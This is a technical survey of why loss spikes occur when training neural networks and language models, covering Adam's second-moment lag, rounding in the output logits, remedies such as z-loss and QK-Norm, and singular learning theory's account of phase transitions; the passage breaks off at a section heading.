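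This sequence provably occurs for one weight on a parabola without momentum ($\beta_1=0$) if $\beta_2$ is large enough. In an example with momentum and $\beta_2=0.99$, the curvature passed the limit at epoch 782, but $v$ did not start to recover until epoch 845. In between, $\sqrt v$ decayed by about 0.5% per epoch and fell by another 27%, which left the effective learning rate about 37% above the limit. With $\beta_1=0.6$ and $\beta_2=0.5$, the estimate $v$ followed the gradients closely, and the oscillations stayed small.

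A high $\beta_2$ also slows the recovery. For $\sqrt v$ to double in one step, the gradient must be about 55 times $\sqrt v$ when $\beta_2=0.999$, but only 5.6 times $\sqrt v$ when $\beta_2=0.9$.

### Predicting and preventing spikes

The example with curvatures of 2.1 and 0.1 showed that the loss can fall for a while after the sharpness passes the limit. Bai and colleagues therefore predict spikes from the curvature along the gradient $g$:

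$$\lambda_{\rm grad}=u_t^{\top}\hat H_t\,u_t,\qquad u_t=\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}.$$

They expect a spike when $\lambda_{\rm grad}$ exceeds $2/\eta$.

In a small network that learned a sum of two sine waves, the largest eigenvalue exceeded the limit at ten time steps, but the loss spiked only seven times, each time when $\lambda_{\rm grad}$ also exceeded it. In a larger network, the largest eigenvalue passed the limit at epoch 179, and $\lambda_{\rm grad}$ passed it at epoch 184, when the loss spiked. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 at that moment prevented the spike by capping the effective learning rate.

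The measure is noisier with random batches. For a transformer with 10 million parameters, Bai and colleagues required $\lambda_{\rm grad}$ to stay above the limit for three consecutive steps, and this criterion matched all seven spikes. But at each step it uses the value from the next step, so it is more useful for identifying spikes than for forecasting them.

The match is also weaker evidence about the cause than it seems. For gradient descent, Bai and colleagues prove that the loss rises in a step if and only if a suitable average of the curvature along that step exceeds $2/\eta$, so any spike meets this condition, whatever caused it. For Adam the equivalence is only approximate, because its steps do not follow the gradient exactly, but the same caution applies.

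Before each spike in the 10-million-parameter model, $v$ for the affected layers decayed by a factor of 0.999003 per step, almost exactly $\beta_2=0.999$, as expected if the current gradients contributed almost nothing. Lowering $\beta_2$ to 0.9 reduced the spikes. The largest test used a 187-million-parameter language model trained on 100 billion tokens. There, $\lambda_{\rm grad}$ exceeded the limit during the one spike that Bai and colleagues examined in detail, and spikes became less frequent when they lowered $\beta_2$ from 0.999 to 0.9 or 0.85. This supports the idea that the slow response of $v$ helps cause spikes, although it does not show that every spike in such a model has this cause.

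### Are low-loss regions simply sharper?

Xiaolong Li, Zhi-Qin John Xu and Zhongwang Zhang earlier proposed that spikes occur because regions of lower loss are sharper, so as the loss falls, training eventually reaches a region where the learning rate is too large. Bai and colleagues object that Adam produces spikes even on a parabola, which has the same curvature everywhere. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) likewise models spikes using linear regression with a quadratic loss. In several of Bai and colleagues' networks, the ordinary sharpness levelled off while the preconditioned sharpness kept rising.

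This shows that a spike can occur without rising sharpness, though sharpness may still cause some spikes. The small sine-wave network also had two spikes under plain gradient descent, which has no second-moment estimate, so the shape of the loss must have caused them. Bai and colleagues accept that both effects probably interact in large models.

The curvature can rise for reasons other than a falling loss. *Weight-norm Criticality* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026) studied networks with normalization layers, which rescale the activity passing through them. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by a positive constant leaves the loss unchanged, but halving them quadruples the curvature in those weights. Weight decay keeps shrinking these weights, and strong decay can push the curvature past $2/\eta$. When trained on handwritten digits, networks with normalization had spikes caused by stronger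 weight decay, but otherwise similar networks without it did not.

### A bifurcation, not a phase transition

A bifurcation is a qualitative change in the long-run behaviour of an update rule as a setting passes a threshold. The limit at $2/\eta$ is an example, and it requires only one weight. Take the loss $\frac14(u^2-1)^2$, which has a curvature of 2 at its minimum $u=1$. For learning rates below 1, a run that starts near this minimum converges to it. Slightly above 1, the run ends up alternating between two values whose distance is

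$$\sqrt{1-\frac1\eta}.$$

Farid reports that the run cycles through four values once $\eta$ times the curvature reaches about 2.48, and shows no short repeating pattern from about 2.62.

The distance between the two values is a good order parameter. It is zero below the threshold and rises like a square root above it, as the magnetization does in Landau's potential for a continuous transition. But the only limit involved is infinitely many steps. The growth factor $1-\eta h$ does not depend on the number of weights, so we have no reason to expect sharper spikes in larger networks. Describing the change as a bifurcation is enough to locate the threshold exactly, whereas calling it a phase transition would also imply an effect of network size that the theory does not predict.

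A loss spike differs even from a lasting change of this kind because the network does not stay in a new regime. The ratio of the preconditioned curvature to $2/\eta$ rises above 1 and then falls below it again. After most spikes, the loss soon returns to its earlier course, and most spikes were brief even in the production-size runs of *K2-Horizon*.

Bai and colleagues trained transformers on 1,800 short sequences and found that loss spikes had four outcomes. After some spikes, both training and test loss continued as before, and after others, neither recovered. After the rest, test loss either improved quickly or stopped improving. The curvature along the gradient exceeded the limit in all four cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish a harmless spike from a damaging or useful one.

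### Slingshots during grokking

Loss spikes may be linked to changes in learning in some networks that grok without weight decay. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a network on modular division using Power and colleagues' setup. The network fit the training data at about step 300, and its test accuracy first improved after step 100,000. In between, it went through repeated cycles in which the last layer's weights grew rapidly, the loss spiked, and the growth stopped. Its internal features barely changed during the growth but changed quickly at the spike, when test accuracy typically rose too.

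Thilak and colleagues attributed these slingshots to high curvature combined with Adam's small $\varepsilon$. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, traced the trigger to rounding. Once the network is extremely confident, the computer rounds the gradient for the correct answer to exactly zero, while the gradients for the wrong answers stay slightly above zero. The gradients no longer cancel, and the resulting drift makes the last layer's average weights and its input features amplify each other. Eventually the network becomes less confident about some examples, and their gradients reappear. By then Adam's second-moment estimate is tiny, so the update is more than 40 times larger than usual and the predictions become almost random.

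Calculating only the loss in higher precision removed the spikes, which is strong evidence that rounding triggers them. Liu and colleagues also argue that slingshots are not an edge-of-stability effect, because the ordinary curvature approaches zero late in training. This argument is less convincing because Adam's stability depends on the preconditioned curvature, which can be large when $v$ is tiny. Their explanation involves the same slow estimate as Bai and colleagues' account, but a different trigger. Rounding cannot explain all of Adam's spikes, because the spikes that occur when Adam minimizes a parabola disappear if $\varepsilon$ is large enough to cap the effective learning rate, even as the loss falls to $10^{-300}$.

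In Liu and colleagues' run, each spike coincided with a jump in test accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 steps. They suggest that spikes move the network to a different region, where it can find a more general solution. Thilak and colleagues' experiments with $\varepsilon$ are consistent with this. At $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ there were no slingshots, and the network had not generalized after 500,000 steps. But a larger $\varepsilon$ also makes Adam's steps smaller when gradients are tiny, which could delay generalization on its own. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) reports that limiting the size of the gradients made the spikes smaller and slowed generalization without preventing it. Some spikes remained, so this does not show whether the network could have generalized without any.

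Grokking does not require spikes, since many networks grok with weight decay, which suppresses slingshots. It is harder to test whether spikes help in runs without weight decay. Higher precision removes them, but it also restores the gradients that rounding had set to zero, and those could improve test accuracy directly. Liu and colleagues also removed the spikes by subtracting the average from the gradients of all the answers, so that the gradients sum to zero again. This leaves the rounding in the loss calculation, but it too changes the gradients. A more direct test would copy a network just before a spike, limit the size of only the next few updates in one copy, and compare the two copies' test accuracy over time.

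## Loss spikes in large language model pretraining

The largest PaLM model had about 20 loss spikes during training. *COPUS* recounts that Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) got past them by returning to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before each spike, skipping the batch of data that had triggered it, and continuing. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* reports that the spikes did not come back when they trained on the same batches from other checkpoints, which suggests that the data alone were not at fault.

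A batch can cause a spike at one point in training and be harmless at another, so spikes seem to require both particular data and a model in a vulnerable state. For example, a run just below the stability threshold might cross it on a batch with unusually high curvature, while a run well below the threshold would not. It is less clear how much skipping batches helped, because PaLM's developers also rewound the run, which can be enough on its own.

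### The K2-Horizon record

*K2-Horizon* describes a family of six models whose developers released their training logs. They counted spikes even on branches that they later discarded by going back to a checkpoint. Their detector compares the loss $y_t$ at step $t$ with its recent history:

$$z_t=\frac{y_t-m_t}{1.4826\;\mathrm{MAD}_t}.$$

Here $m_t$ is the median loss over a trailing window of 1% of the run, and $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median distance between the losses in that window and $m_t$. The factor 1.4826 turns the denominator into a standard deviation if the fluctuations follow a bell curve. An episode starts when $z_t$ exceeds 5 and ends once $z_t$ has stayed below 2 for three steps. In the 375-billion-parameter flagship model, a rise in loss from 0.89 to 1.07 gave a $z_t$ of about 15, so a rise of roughly 0.06 is enough to start an episode.

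Detectors that rely on a median of recent losses can miss slow failures, because the median also rises if the loss climbs over thousands of steps. *EnergyCal* (2026), a paper on loss spikes with newer optimizers, notes that its own adaptive detector can miss persistently high loss.

| Model | Peak learning rate | Steps | Episodes kept | Episodes on discarded branches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
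| 0.9B | 0.0008 | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7B | 0.0004 | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B | 0.0003 | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32B | 0.00015 | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36B | 0.0004 | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 0.00014 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 0.00014 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

The flagship trained in two phases on different mixes of data. In phase 1, 69% of its episodes were on branches that never became part of the final model. The figure of 184 counts a spike again each time it recurred in a replay, so there were fewer separate problems. Of the flagship's 40 rollbacks, defined as rewinds of more than the 250 steps between checkpoints, 35 followed a spike, and the deepest discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens of training. Most spikes were much less serious. Half of the phase-1 episodes that remained in the final history lasted four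 steps or fewer.

Spikes did not become steadily more common with size. The 3.7B and 36B models in the table saw the same batches at every step, with the same peak learning rate and weight decay, but the 3.7B model had 225 episodes in its final history and the 36B model had 30. The data can't explain this difference, but it's hard to say what does, because the models differ in architecture as well as size.

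The learning rate probably affects when spikes occur. In the runs that held the learning rate at its peak, between 43 and 67% of spikes occurred in the first 40% of the run. For the 0.9B model, whose learning rate fell throughout, 91% did. The developers suspect that the falling rate suppressed later spikes, which would fit a stability threshold that rises as the learning rate falls. But the 0.9B model, the only one with such a schedule, was also their smallest.

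### Warning signs and replays

The gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, is an obvious candidate for a warning sign. In the flagship, a gradient norm one standard deviation above normal (on a log scale) during the previous ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. Rises 11 to 100 steps before a spike did not measurably help predict it. Even the later rises are of little practical use because spikes are rare. Phase 1 had 267 episodes in at least 210,000 steps, so the chance that one starts at a given step is at most about 0.13%, and multiplying the odds by 1.9 raises it to about 0.24%. The developers add that the rise may already be part of the spike.

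One stretch of phase 1 nearly repeats PaLM's test. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped to about 18, roughly twenty times its usual level. The developers' system then restarted the run from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Six of the next ten attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those six spiked at that step or within the next four. Spikes would almost never cluster this closely by chance. Yet after a rollback to step 196,000, the run passed the same point without a spike.

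*K2-Horizon* mentions no change to the data for that rollback. If there was none, the run processed the same batches with slightly different weights, perhaps because small rounding differences had built up over 3,500 steps. Rewinding would then have been enough, without skipping any batches. But more spikes followed near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and then near 200,520, where the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than 40 times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past the spike.

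Benchmark scores can also fall sharply without a loss spike. The 3.7B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, fell by about 28 percentage points during mid-training, a later stage on more carefully chosen text. Its score on a set of maths word problems fell by about 15 points. The loss did not spike, and both scores had recovered by the next evaluated checkpoint. The flagship had similar brief drops on two other tests. *K2-Horizon* gives no cause. A temporary change in how the model formats its answers could produce such a drop with little effect on the average loss, but so could a brief loss of ability.

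### When a harmless drift becomes harmful

Some runs fail much more slowly. Zaiqian Chen and colleagues, who wrote *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, call these failures time-bomb spikes. A run looks normal for most of training, then its loss starts to rise and never recovers. They trace this to the model's last layer, which gives every token $i$ in the vocabulary a score $z_i$, called a logit. The scores determine the probabilities:

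$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Adding the same number $c$ to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by $e^c$. In exact arithmetic, this doesn't change the probabilities, the loss, or the gradients that reach the rest of the network.

Training with Adam shifts the average logit. Each logit is the dot product of a token's output embedding (a list of weights) and the network's final activity $h$. The gradient for that embedding is $(p_i-y_i)h$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to token $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Since the $p_i$ and the $y_i$ each add up to 1, these gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary, and plain gradient descent leaves the average embedding unchanged. Adam divides each gradient by its own recent size, which is small for rare tokens. The updates then no longer sum to zero, so the average embedding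 drifts, which changes the average logit.

The drift does damage because computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones. BF16, a 16-bit number format that most large runs use for speed, keeps about eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. Suppose two tokens have logits of 0 and 1, which give them probabilities of 27% and 73%. If both logits shift down by 1,025, BF16 rounds both to −1,024, and the model gives each token a probability of 50%.

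Zaiqian Chen and colleagues tested this with 28-million-parameter models trained on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount usually considered optimal for that size. They changed the precision of the last layer only. FP32 is a 32-bit format, "mixed" means storing the weights in FP32 but multiplying them in BF16, and "pure BF16" means storing the weights in BF16 as well. The table gives the number of failures among five seeds:

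| Peak learning rate | FP32 | Mixed | Pure BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | – | – | 0 |
| 0.003 | – | 0 | 4 |
| 0.01 | – | 0 | 5 |
| 0.03 | – | 2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The comparison at a learning rate of 0.1 is convincing because the logits grew in both FP32 and BF16, but only the BF16 runs failed, after their rounding error had grown by orders of magnitude. Growing logits were therefore not enough to cause the failure within this training length.

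It is unclear whether this happens in ordinary training. Large runs normally use mixed precision. *K2-Horizon*'s developers lowered the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the number of active parameters, and extending their rule to 28 million parameters gives a rate of roughly 0.0045. None of the ten mixed-precision runs at the nearest tested rates, 0.003 and 0.01, failed. Zaiqian Chen and colleagues also turned off weight decay and used small batches, because both make the failure happen sooner. They counted a run as failed after three consecutive evaluations at least 0.01 above the best loss so far, which is a fairly sensitive criterion.

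Rounding also triggers the slingshots that occur in some grokking networks, but there the error is in the gradient for the correct answer. Correcting the loss calculation to fix that error delayed the time-bomb spikes in pure BF16 without preventing them, so the two problems overlap but are not the same. With mixed precision, no run failed within the 16 billion tokens, although the logits kept growing.

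### Fast spikes

Other spikes rise within a few steps and usually recover. Zaiqian Chen and colleagues produced them in models with 162 million parameters or more, again at high learning rates. Most of the rise came from a tiny share of the tokens, some of which had losses above 100. If 0.2% of tokens have a loss of 100 each, they add 0.2 to the average loss.

In the worst case the researchers found, the text ended in "Command" and the model had to predict "ery" to complete "Commandery". It gave almost all the probability to "ible" instead, which produced a loss of 610. When they replaced "Command" with a comma and kept the same target, the loss fell to 12.7.

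Ignoring the worst 0.2% of tokens removed the visible spikes, but the model then learned less well. Skipping whole batches and restoring an earlier optimizer state only postponed the next spike. As in the flagship's replays, particular data triggered the spikes, but avoiding that data left the model vulnerable to more.

A small architectural change, adding the usual trainable factor for each unit to these models' normalization layers, made much more difference. All five seeds had fast spikes without that factor and trained smoothly with it. Time-bomb spikes occurred even with the factor, which is a good reason to treat the two kinds of spike as separate problems.

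### Keeping the output logits small

Chowdhery and colleagues introduced the most common remedy, z-loss, for PaLM. It adds the penalty

$$\lambda\,(\log Z)^2,\qquad Z=\sum_j e^{z_j},\qquad \lambda=10^{-4}.$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every logit raises $\log Z$ by exactly $c$ but leaves the ordinary loss unchanged, so the penalty limits a shift that the ordinary loss does not. The penalty is 0.01 when $\log Z$ is 10 and rises to 1, comparable to the loss itself, when $\log Z$ is 100. Soft-capping, another remedy, squeezes every logit into a fixed range, typically −30 to 30.

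Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, argue that z-loss and soft-capping treat the symptom rather than the cause. Their method subtracts the average output embedding from every embedding after each training step, which removes the drift in that average and, in exact arithmetic, does not change the predictions. They trained models with 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, and measured how far the final loss was above its best value, averaged over the learning rates. The gap was 0.31 to 0.51 without any remedy, 0.03 to 0.24 with z-loss, and 0.03 to 0.06 with centring. Soft-capping did about as well as centring, so treating the symptom may be good enough.

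Zaiqian Chen and colleagues prevent the drift by training the last layer with momentum SGD, which averages recent gradients but does not rescale them token by token, so the gradients still cancel. In 404-million-parameter models prone to fast spikes, this method reached a loss between 3.17 and 3.19 at every learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3. Centring failed at learning rates of 0.21 and above, and z-loss failed at 0.25 and above. At 0.1, z-loss did slightly better than momentum SGD (3.16 against 3.19), so momentum SGD's advantage appears only at learning rates that few people would choose. In pure BF16, models also learned noticeably less well with momentum SGD on the last layer than with the other remedies.

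In Marin, an open project that documents its training as it happens, the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model began to rise slowly late in training, when the learning rate was low. The project's log *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill* links the rise to very large weights in the last layer and reports that adding z-loss fixed it, but nobody tested whether rounding was involved.

### Keeping attention under control

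An attention head multiplies a query from one token by a key from another, and the result, called an attention logit, determines how much attention the second token gets. If queries and keys grow, attention logits grow even faster. Query-key normalization (QK-Norm) rescales the queries and keys before the head multiplies them.

Marin's next model, with 32 billion parameters, had many loss spikes during its first 70,000 steps, even though z-loss was on. The developers lowered the limit on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2, then limited the size of the updates, and then skipped steps with unusually large updates, a rule borrowed from the OLMo models. Skipping these steps seemed promising because Marin had noticed that large updates always came before loss spikes, but it only made the spikes less severe. Around step 80,000, the model had spikes that these measures could not contain.

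The developers tried three fixes, each starting from the checkpoint at step 80,000. Rebuilding the optimizer's state helped for only a few thousand steps, and switching to another optimizer without retuning the learning-rate schedule also failed. When they added QK-Norm, the loss jumped once because the architecture had changed, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and showed no more spikes in the following 80,000 steps. Because all three attempts started from the same weights, this is unusually good evidence for a large run that QK-Norm stopped the spikes. It does not quite prove that growing attention logits caused them, because QK-Norm also changes the curvature of the loss. QK-Norm is also not always necessary, since Marin's 8-billion-parameter model and a trial run with 70 billion parameters were stable without it.

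The optimizer can make this problem worse. Muon, which many developers now use instead of Adam for most weights, adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, so that the update is about equally strong in every direction. *Kimi K2* (2025) found that attention logits exploded more often with Muon than with AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, the logits soon exceeded 1,000. The paper's remedy, QK-Clip, applies whenever the largest attention logit $S$ in a head exceeds 100. It multiplies both the query weights and the key weights of that head by $\sqrt{100/S}$, so a logit of 400 would come down to 100. The full Kimi K2 model, with about a trillion parameters, then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Its logits hit the cap early and settled below it after about 30% of the run.

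QK-Clip may not be enough to keep training stable at higher learning rates. *Musec* (2026) compares optimizers on three small language models. At the highest learning rate, Muon failed on all three, while Muon with QK-Clip failed on two and ended with a much worse loss on the third. The paper's method, which limits Muon's momentum, stayed stable as the learning rate rose.

### Adam's memory and sudden changes of schedule

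Lowering $\beta_2$ reduces the lag in Adam's second-moment estimate and made spikes rarer in Bai and colleagues' largest model. But all the *K2-Horizon* models used a $\beta_2$ of 0.95 instead of the usual 0.999 and still had hundreds of spikes, so a lower $\beta_2$ does not prevent spikes by itself. Nobody knows how many more there would have been at 0.999.

The lag is easiest to see when developers change the schedule abruptly. In *COPUS*, the clearest spikes came when the batch size increased and the learning rate rose with it. Adam's estimate still reflected the earlier gradients, so the steps were too large until the estimate caught up. In *Musec*, the loss spiked with every optimizer near step 400, when the schedule raised the learning rate by 52%, doubled the batch size and widened the attention window at once. The abrupt changes are enough to explain these spikes, and more gradual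 changes should reduce them.

### Spikes in mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many parallel blocks called experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports loss spikes in two such models, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Going back to a checkpoint helped only temporarily. The spikes consistently came with extreme values in the expert layers, and the routing seemed to make those values more extreme.

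The developers found two remedies. One limits the values inside the experts, for example to between −10 and 10 in one component. The other, anticipatory routing, chooses the experts using slightly older weights, so that the router and the rest of the network no longer change in sync. It adds about 20% to training time while it is on, so the system turns it on only after a spike and a short rollback. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that both remedies work, but it does not compare training with and without them or establish why they work.

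### Which causes hold at large scale

Reports of runs without spikes are hard to interpret, because developers rarely repeat a large run without the remedy meant to prevent them. Kimi K2's developers made no such comparison at full size. The abstract of a talk in AI Council's *Model Systems* describes Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter mixture of experts that trained on 17 trillion tokens with no spikes. When its routing began to collapse partway through training, the developers made six changes at once, so the outcome cannot be credited to any one of them.

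Small models allow proper comparisons but usually need very high learning rates to become unstable. Zaiqian Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not fully apply to larger models. Farid leaves open whether the spikes in large runs are catapults, crossings of the stability threshold, or escapes from one valley of the loss into another.

| Suspected cause | Evidence from large runs | Evidence from small models |
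|---|---|---|
| Bad data alone | Against: replays in PaLM and the 375B K2-Horizon model | Against: skipping batches only delays fast spikes |
| Attention logits | Marin's spikes stopped with QK-Norm at 32B | Muon with QK-Clip still fails at the highest learning rate |
| Drift of the output logits | z-loss stopped a slow rise in Marin's 8B model | Several remedies work at high learning rates |
| Rounding in the last layer | None so far | Strong at 28 million parameters and high learning rates |
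| Lag in Adam's second-moment estimate | Indirect: spikes persist at $\beta_2=0.95$ | A lower $\beta_2$ makes spikes rarer, up to 187 million parameters |
| Extreme values in expert layers | DeepSeek-V4's observations and remedies, without a published comparison | None so far |

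## Inferring one kind of change from another

One K2-Horizon model briefly did much worse on an exam without any spike in its loss, so a smooth loss curve does not guarantee that abilities change smoothly. People often make similar inferences from a change along one axis, such as training time, to another, such as model size. Some of these inferences hold, but only under conditions that have to be checked.

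### From training time to model size

Suppose that a network with $N$ parameters acquires some ability at training step

$$t^*(N)=\frac{10^9}{\sqrt N},$$

so larger networks acquire it sooner, and that every network trains for the same number of steps $T$.

| Parameters | Step at which the ability appears | Present after 100,000 steps? | Present after 200,000 steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 316,000 | No | No |
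| 25 million | 200,000 | No | Just |
| 100 million | 100,000 | Just | Yes |
| 1 billion | 31,600 | Yes | Yes |

With $T=100{,}000$, a sweep over model size shows a threshold at 100 million parameters. Doubling $T$ moves the threshold to 25 million. Nothing in the formula makes either size special, and every network in the table would acquire the ability eventually.

The threshold can also look steep. Suppose the score depends only on $t\sqrt N$ and rises from 10% to 90% while the training time grows by a factor of 1.5. At a fixed $T$, the same rise requires a model $1.5^2=2.25$ times larger, which looks like a jump on a graph that covers four orders of magnitude. If larger models also train for proportionally more steps, the model needs to be only 1.3 times larger.

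As with thresholds in data, longer runs can test whether training time causes the threshold. If it does, scores from runs of different lengths will fall on a single curve when plotted against $T\sqrt N$ (or whatever combination fits the ability). Larger Pythia models did learn to continue a number sequence sooner on average, though some of the smaller ones never learned it.

A threshold in network size does not imply a sudden change during training either. A task may require three layers, but a three-layer network may still learn it gradually.

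### The norm-hierarchy hypothesis

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that emergent abilities arise in this way. In their theory, a network first finds a shortcut, a solution that relies on superficial patterns. Weight decay then slowly pulls it towards a structured solution with smaller weights. If $V$ is the sum of the squared weights, the delay is proportional to

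$$\frac1\gamma\,\log\frac{V_{\text{shortcut}}}{V_{\text{structured}}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the rate at which weight decay shrinks $V$. Take $\gamma=10^{-4}$ per step and a constant of proportionality of 1. A ratio of 100 between the two values of $V$ then gives a delay of about 46,000 steps, and a ratio of 10 gives about 23,000. If the ratio falls as models grow, a training budget of 30,000 steps will separate the small models, which are still using the shortcut, from the large ones. The scores would show a threshold although the loss landscape changes smoothly with size.

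Truong and Truong call this a conjecture, and they did not test it on language models. It depends on the assumption that the ratio falls with size, which they do not derive from their theory but list as a prediction. They also predict that stronger weight decay will lower the threshold size, that the weight norm will peak and then fall before the ability appears, and that thresholds will be sharper on tasks whose two solutions differ clearly in norm.

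Their image experiments give reasons for caution. They trained networks on small photographs with coloured borders that usually indicated the correct class, and tested them on photographs without borders. The formula requires the delay to be inversely proportional to weight decay, but it was not. A falling norm was also a poor sign of success. In two versions of one network that differed only in their type of normalization, the norm fell by about two-thirds in both, but accuracy without borders was 78% in one and 51% in the other.

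In the formal definition, the shortcut has the larger weights, but in the passage on emergent abilities it has the smaller ones. This contradiction also has to be resolved before anyone can test the hypothesis. If the shortcut has the smaller weights, the logarithm is negative, and weight decay would pull the network towards the shortcut.

### Free energy and the amount of data

A more developed theory connects training time with the amount of data. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes Bayesian learning instead of ordinary training. After $n$ examples, every setting $w$ of the weights has a probability

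$$p(w)\propto\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL(w)},$$

where $L$ is the average loss and $\varphi$ is the prior, the probability before any data. This distribution is the posterior. It has the same form as the rule for a magnet, with $n$ in place of $1/kT$.

The free energy of a region of weight space is minus the logarithm of the region's total weight in this formula. For large $n$ it is approximately

$$F\approx nL+\lambda\log n+c,$$

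where $L$ is now the lowest loss in the region, $c$ barely changes with $n$, and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient.

The $\log n$ comes from the volume of good solutions. If the loss rises like $x^2$ in some direction, that direction contributes a factor of $\int e^{-nx^2}dx=\sqrt{\pi/n}$, which adds $\frac12\log n$ to the free energy. A direction in which the loss stays flat adds no $\log n$ term. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Murfet, a mathematician, explains $\lambda$ as half the number of squares in the local formula for the loss. A minimum that needs eight squares has $\lambda=4$, however many weights the network has. Some minima are flatter than any sum of squares, and a direction in which the loss rises like $x^4$ adds only $\frac14$ to $\lambda$. A low $\lambda$ therefore means a simple solution that leaves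 many weights free.

When data are scarce, a simple solution with a higher loss can have the lower free energy. A more complex solution with a lower loss overtakes it, if we ignore $c$, when

$$\frac{n}{\log n}=\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L},$$

where $\Delta\lambda$ is the increase in $\lambda$ and $\Delta L$ is the decrease in loss. Researchers call this switch a Bayesian phase transition.

### From pentagon to hexagon

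Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, checked this in a network small enough to analyse by hand. It compresses six numbers into two and then reconstructs them:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b).$$

In each example, one of six numbers is between 0 and 1 and the rest are zero. The matrix $W$ assigns each of the six numbers an arrow in a plane. In the solutions that matter here, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The 5-gon represents only five of the numbers, while the 6-gon represents all six.

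| Solution | $\lambda$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The 6-gon has to fix three more parameters (two coordinates of the sixth arrow and one bias), which adds 1.5 to $\lambda$. With $\Delta L=0.02055$, the formula gives a crossing at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also include a difference of 2.75 in $c$, because the prior favours small weights and the 6-gon's are larger, and this moves the crossing to 601. When they sampled from the posterior at different $n$, using ten datasets each time, the 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples.

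This agreement depends on a factor of two. They define the probability of an example as proportional to $e^{-\frac12\|x-f(x)\|^2}$, so the loss in the free energy should be half the squared error, but the losses in the table are the full squared error.

| Loss in the free energy | Crossing without the difference in $c$ | Crossing with it |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 445 | 601 |
| Half the squared error | 1,010 | 1,317 |

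The predicted crossing is about twice the observed one if the sampling used the probability as written, but the two agree if the sampling left out the half. The constant is also uncertain, because it includes only the effect of the prior and not, for example, how steeply the loss rises around each solution. To bring the prediction of 1,317 down to 650, the difference in $c$ would have to be about −3.0 instead of 2.75. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the switch happens, but weaker evidence that the formula correctly predicts where.

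The switch is also fairly gradual. If only these two solutions mattered, the 6-gon's share of the probability would rise from 10% at about 480 examples to 90% at about 720. If the differences in loss, $\lambda$ and $c$ were all a hundred times larger, the crossing would stay at 601, but the rise would take only two or three examples. As in the two-state example, the change becomes sharp only if many parts of the system change together.

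### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues also trained the network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes gradient steps on small random batches. The training set had 1,000 examples throughout, so the control variable was the number of steps rather than $n$. In the runs that changed visibly, the loss fell from one plateau to the next, each plateau corresponded to a known polygon, and the estimated $\lambda$ rose each time the loss dropped.

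"Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition" hypothesizes that when a network moves from one solution to another during training, there is also a switch between those two solutions in the posterior, which it calls the transition's "Bayesian antecedent". A switch in the posterior need not occur in training, however. The paper confirmed a switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon in the posterior but never observed SGD make that move, and it suggests that a high barrier can prevent it. It also states that no necessary relation exists between the two kinds of transition.

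Since SGD lowers the loss anyway, the hypothesis mainly requires $\lambda$ to rise. It rose in every transition they observed, and free-energy curves indicated an antecedent for all but two of them. The antecedents of those two would occur at such small $n$ that the result depends on the uncertain constants. The theory also implies a stricter condition, that each transition in a series must lower the loss by less per unit of added $\lambda$ than the one before. Their figures meet this condition, since going from a 4-gon with one positive bias to the 5-gon lowers the loss by 0.018 per unit, and going on to a 5-gon with one positive bias lowers it by 0.005.

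That last step also poses a difficulty, because SGD moved to a solution with a lower posterior probability given its 1,000 training examples. By the same formula, the 5-gon with a positive bias has a higher posterior probability than the plain 5-gon only above about 1,590 examples, and the samples at $n=1{,}000$ did contain more plain 5-gons.

The theory may predict the order of the transitions, but it does not predict when they happen, even if an example counts again each time SGD uses it. With 20 examples per step, the run would then reach 1,590 after 80 steps. But the researchers measured $\lambda$ only every 1,500 steps, so any plateau visible in those measurements must have lasted much longer than 80 steps.

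### Later tests

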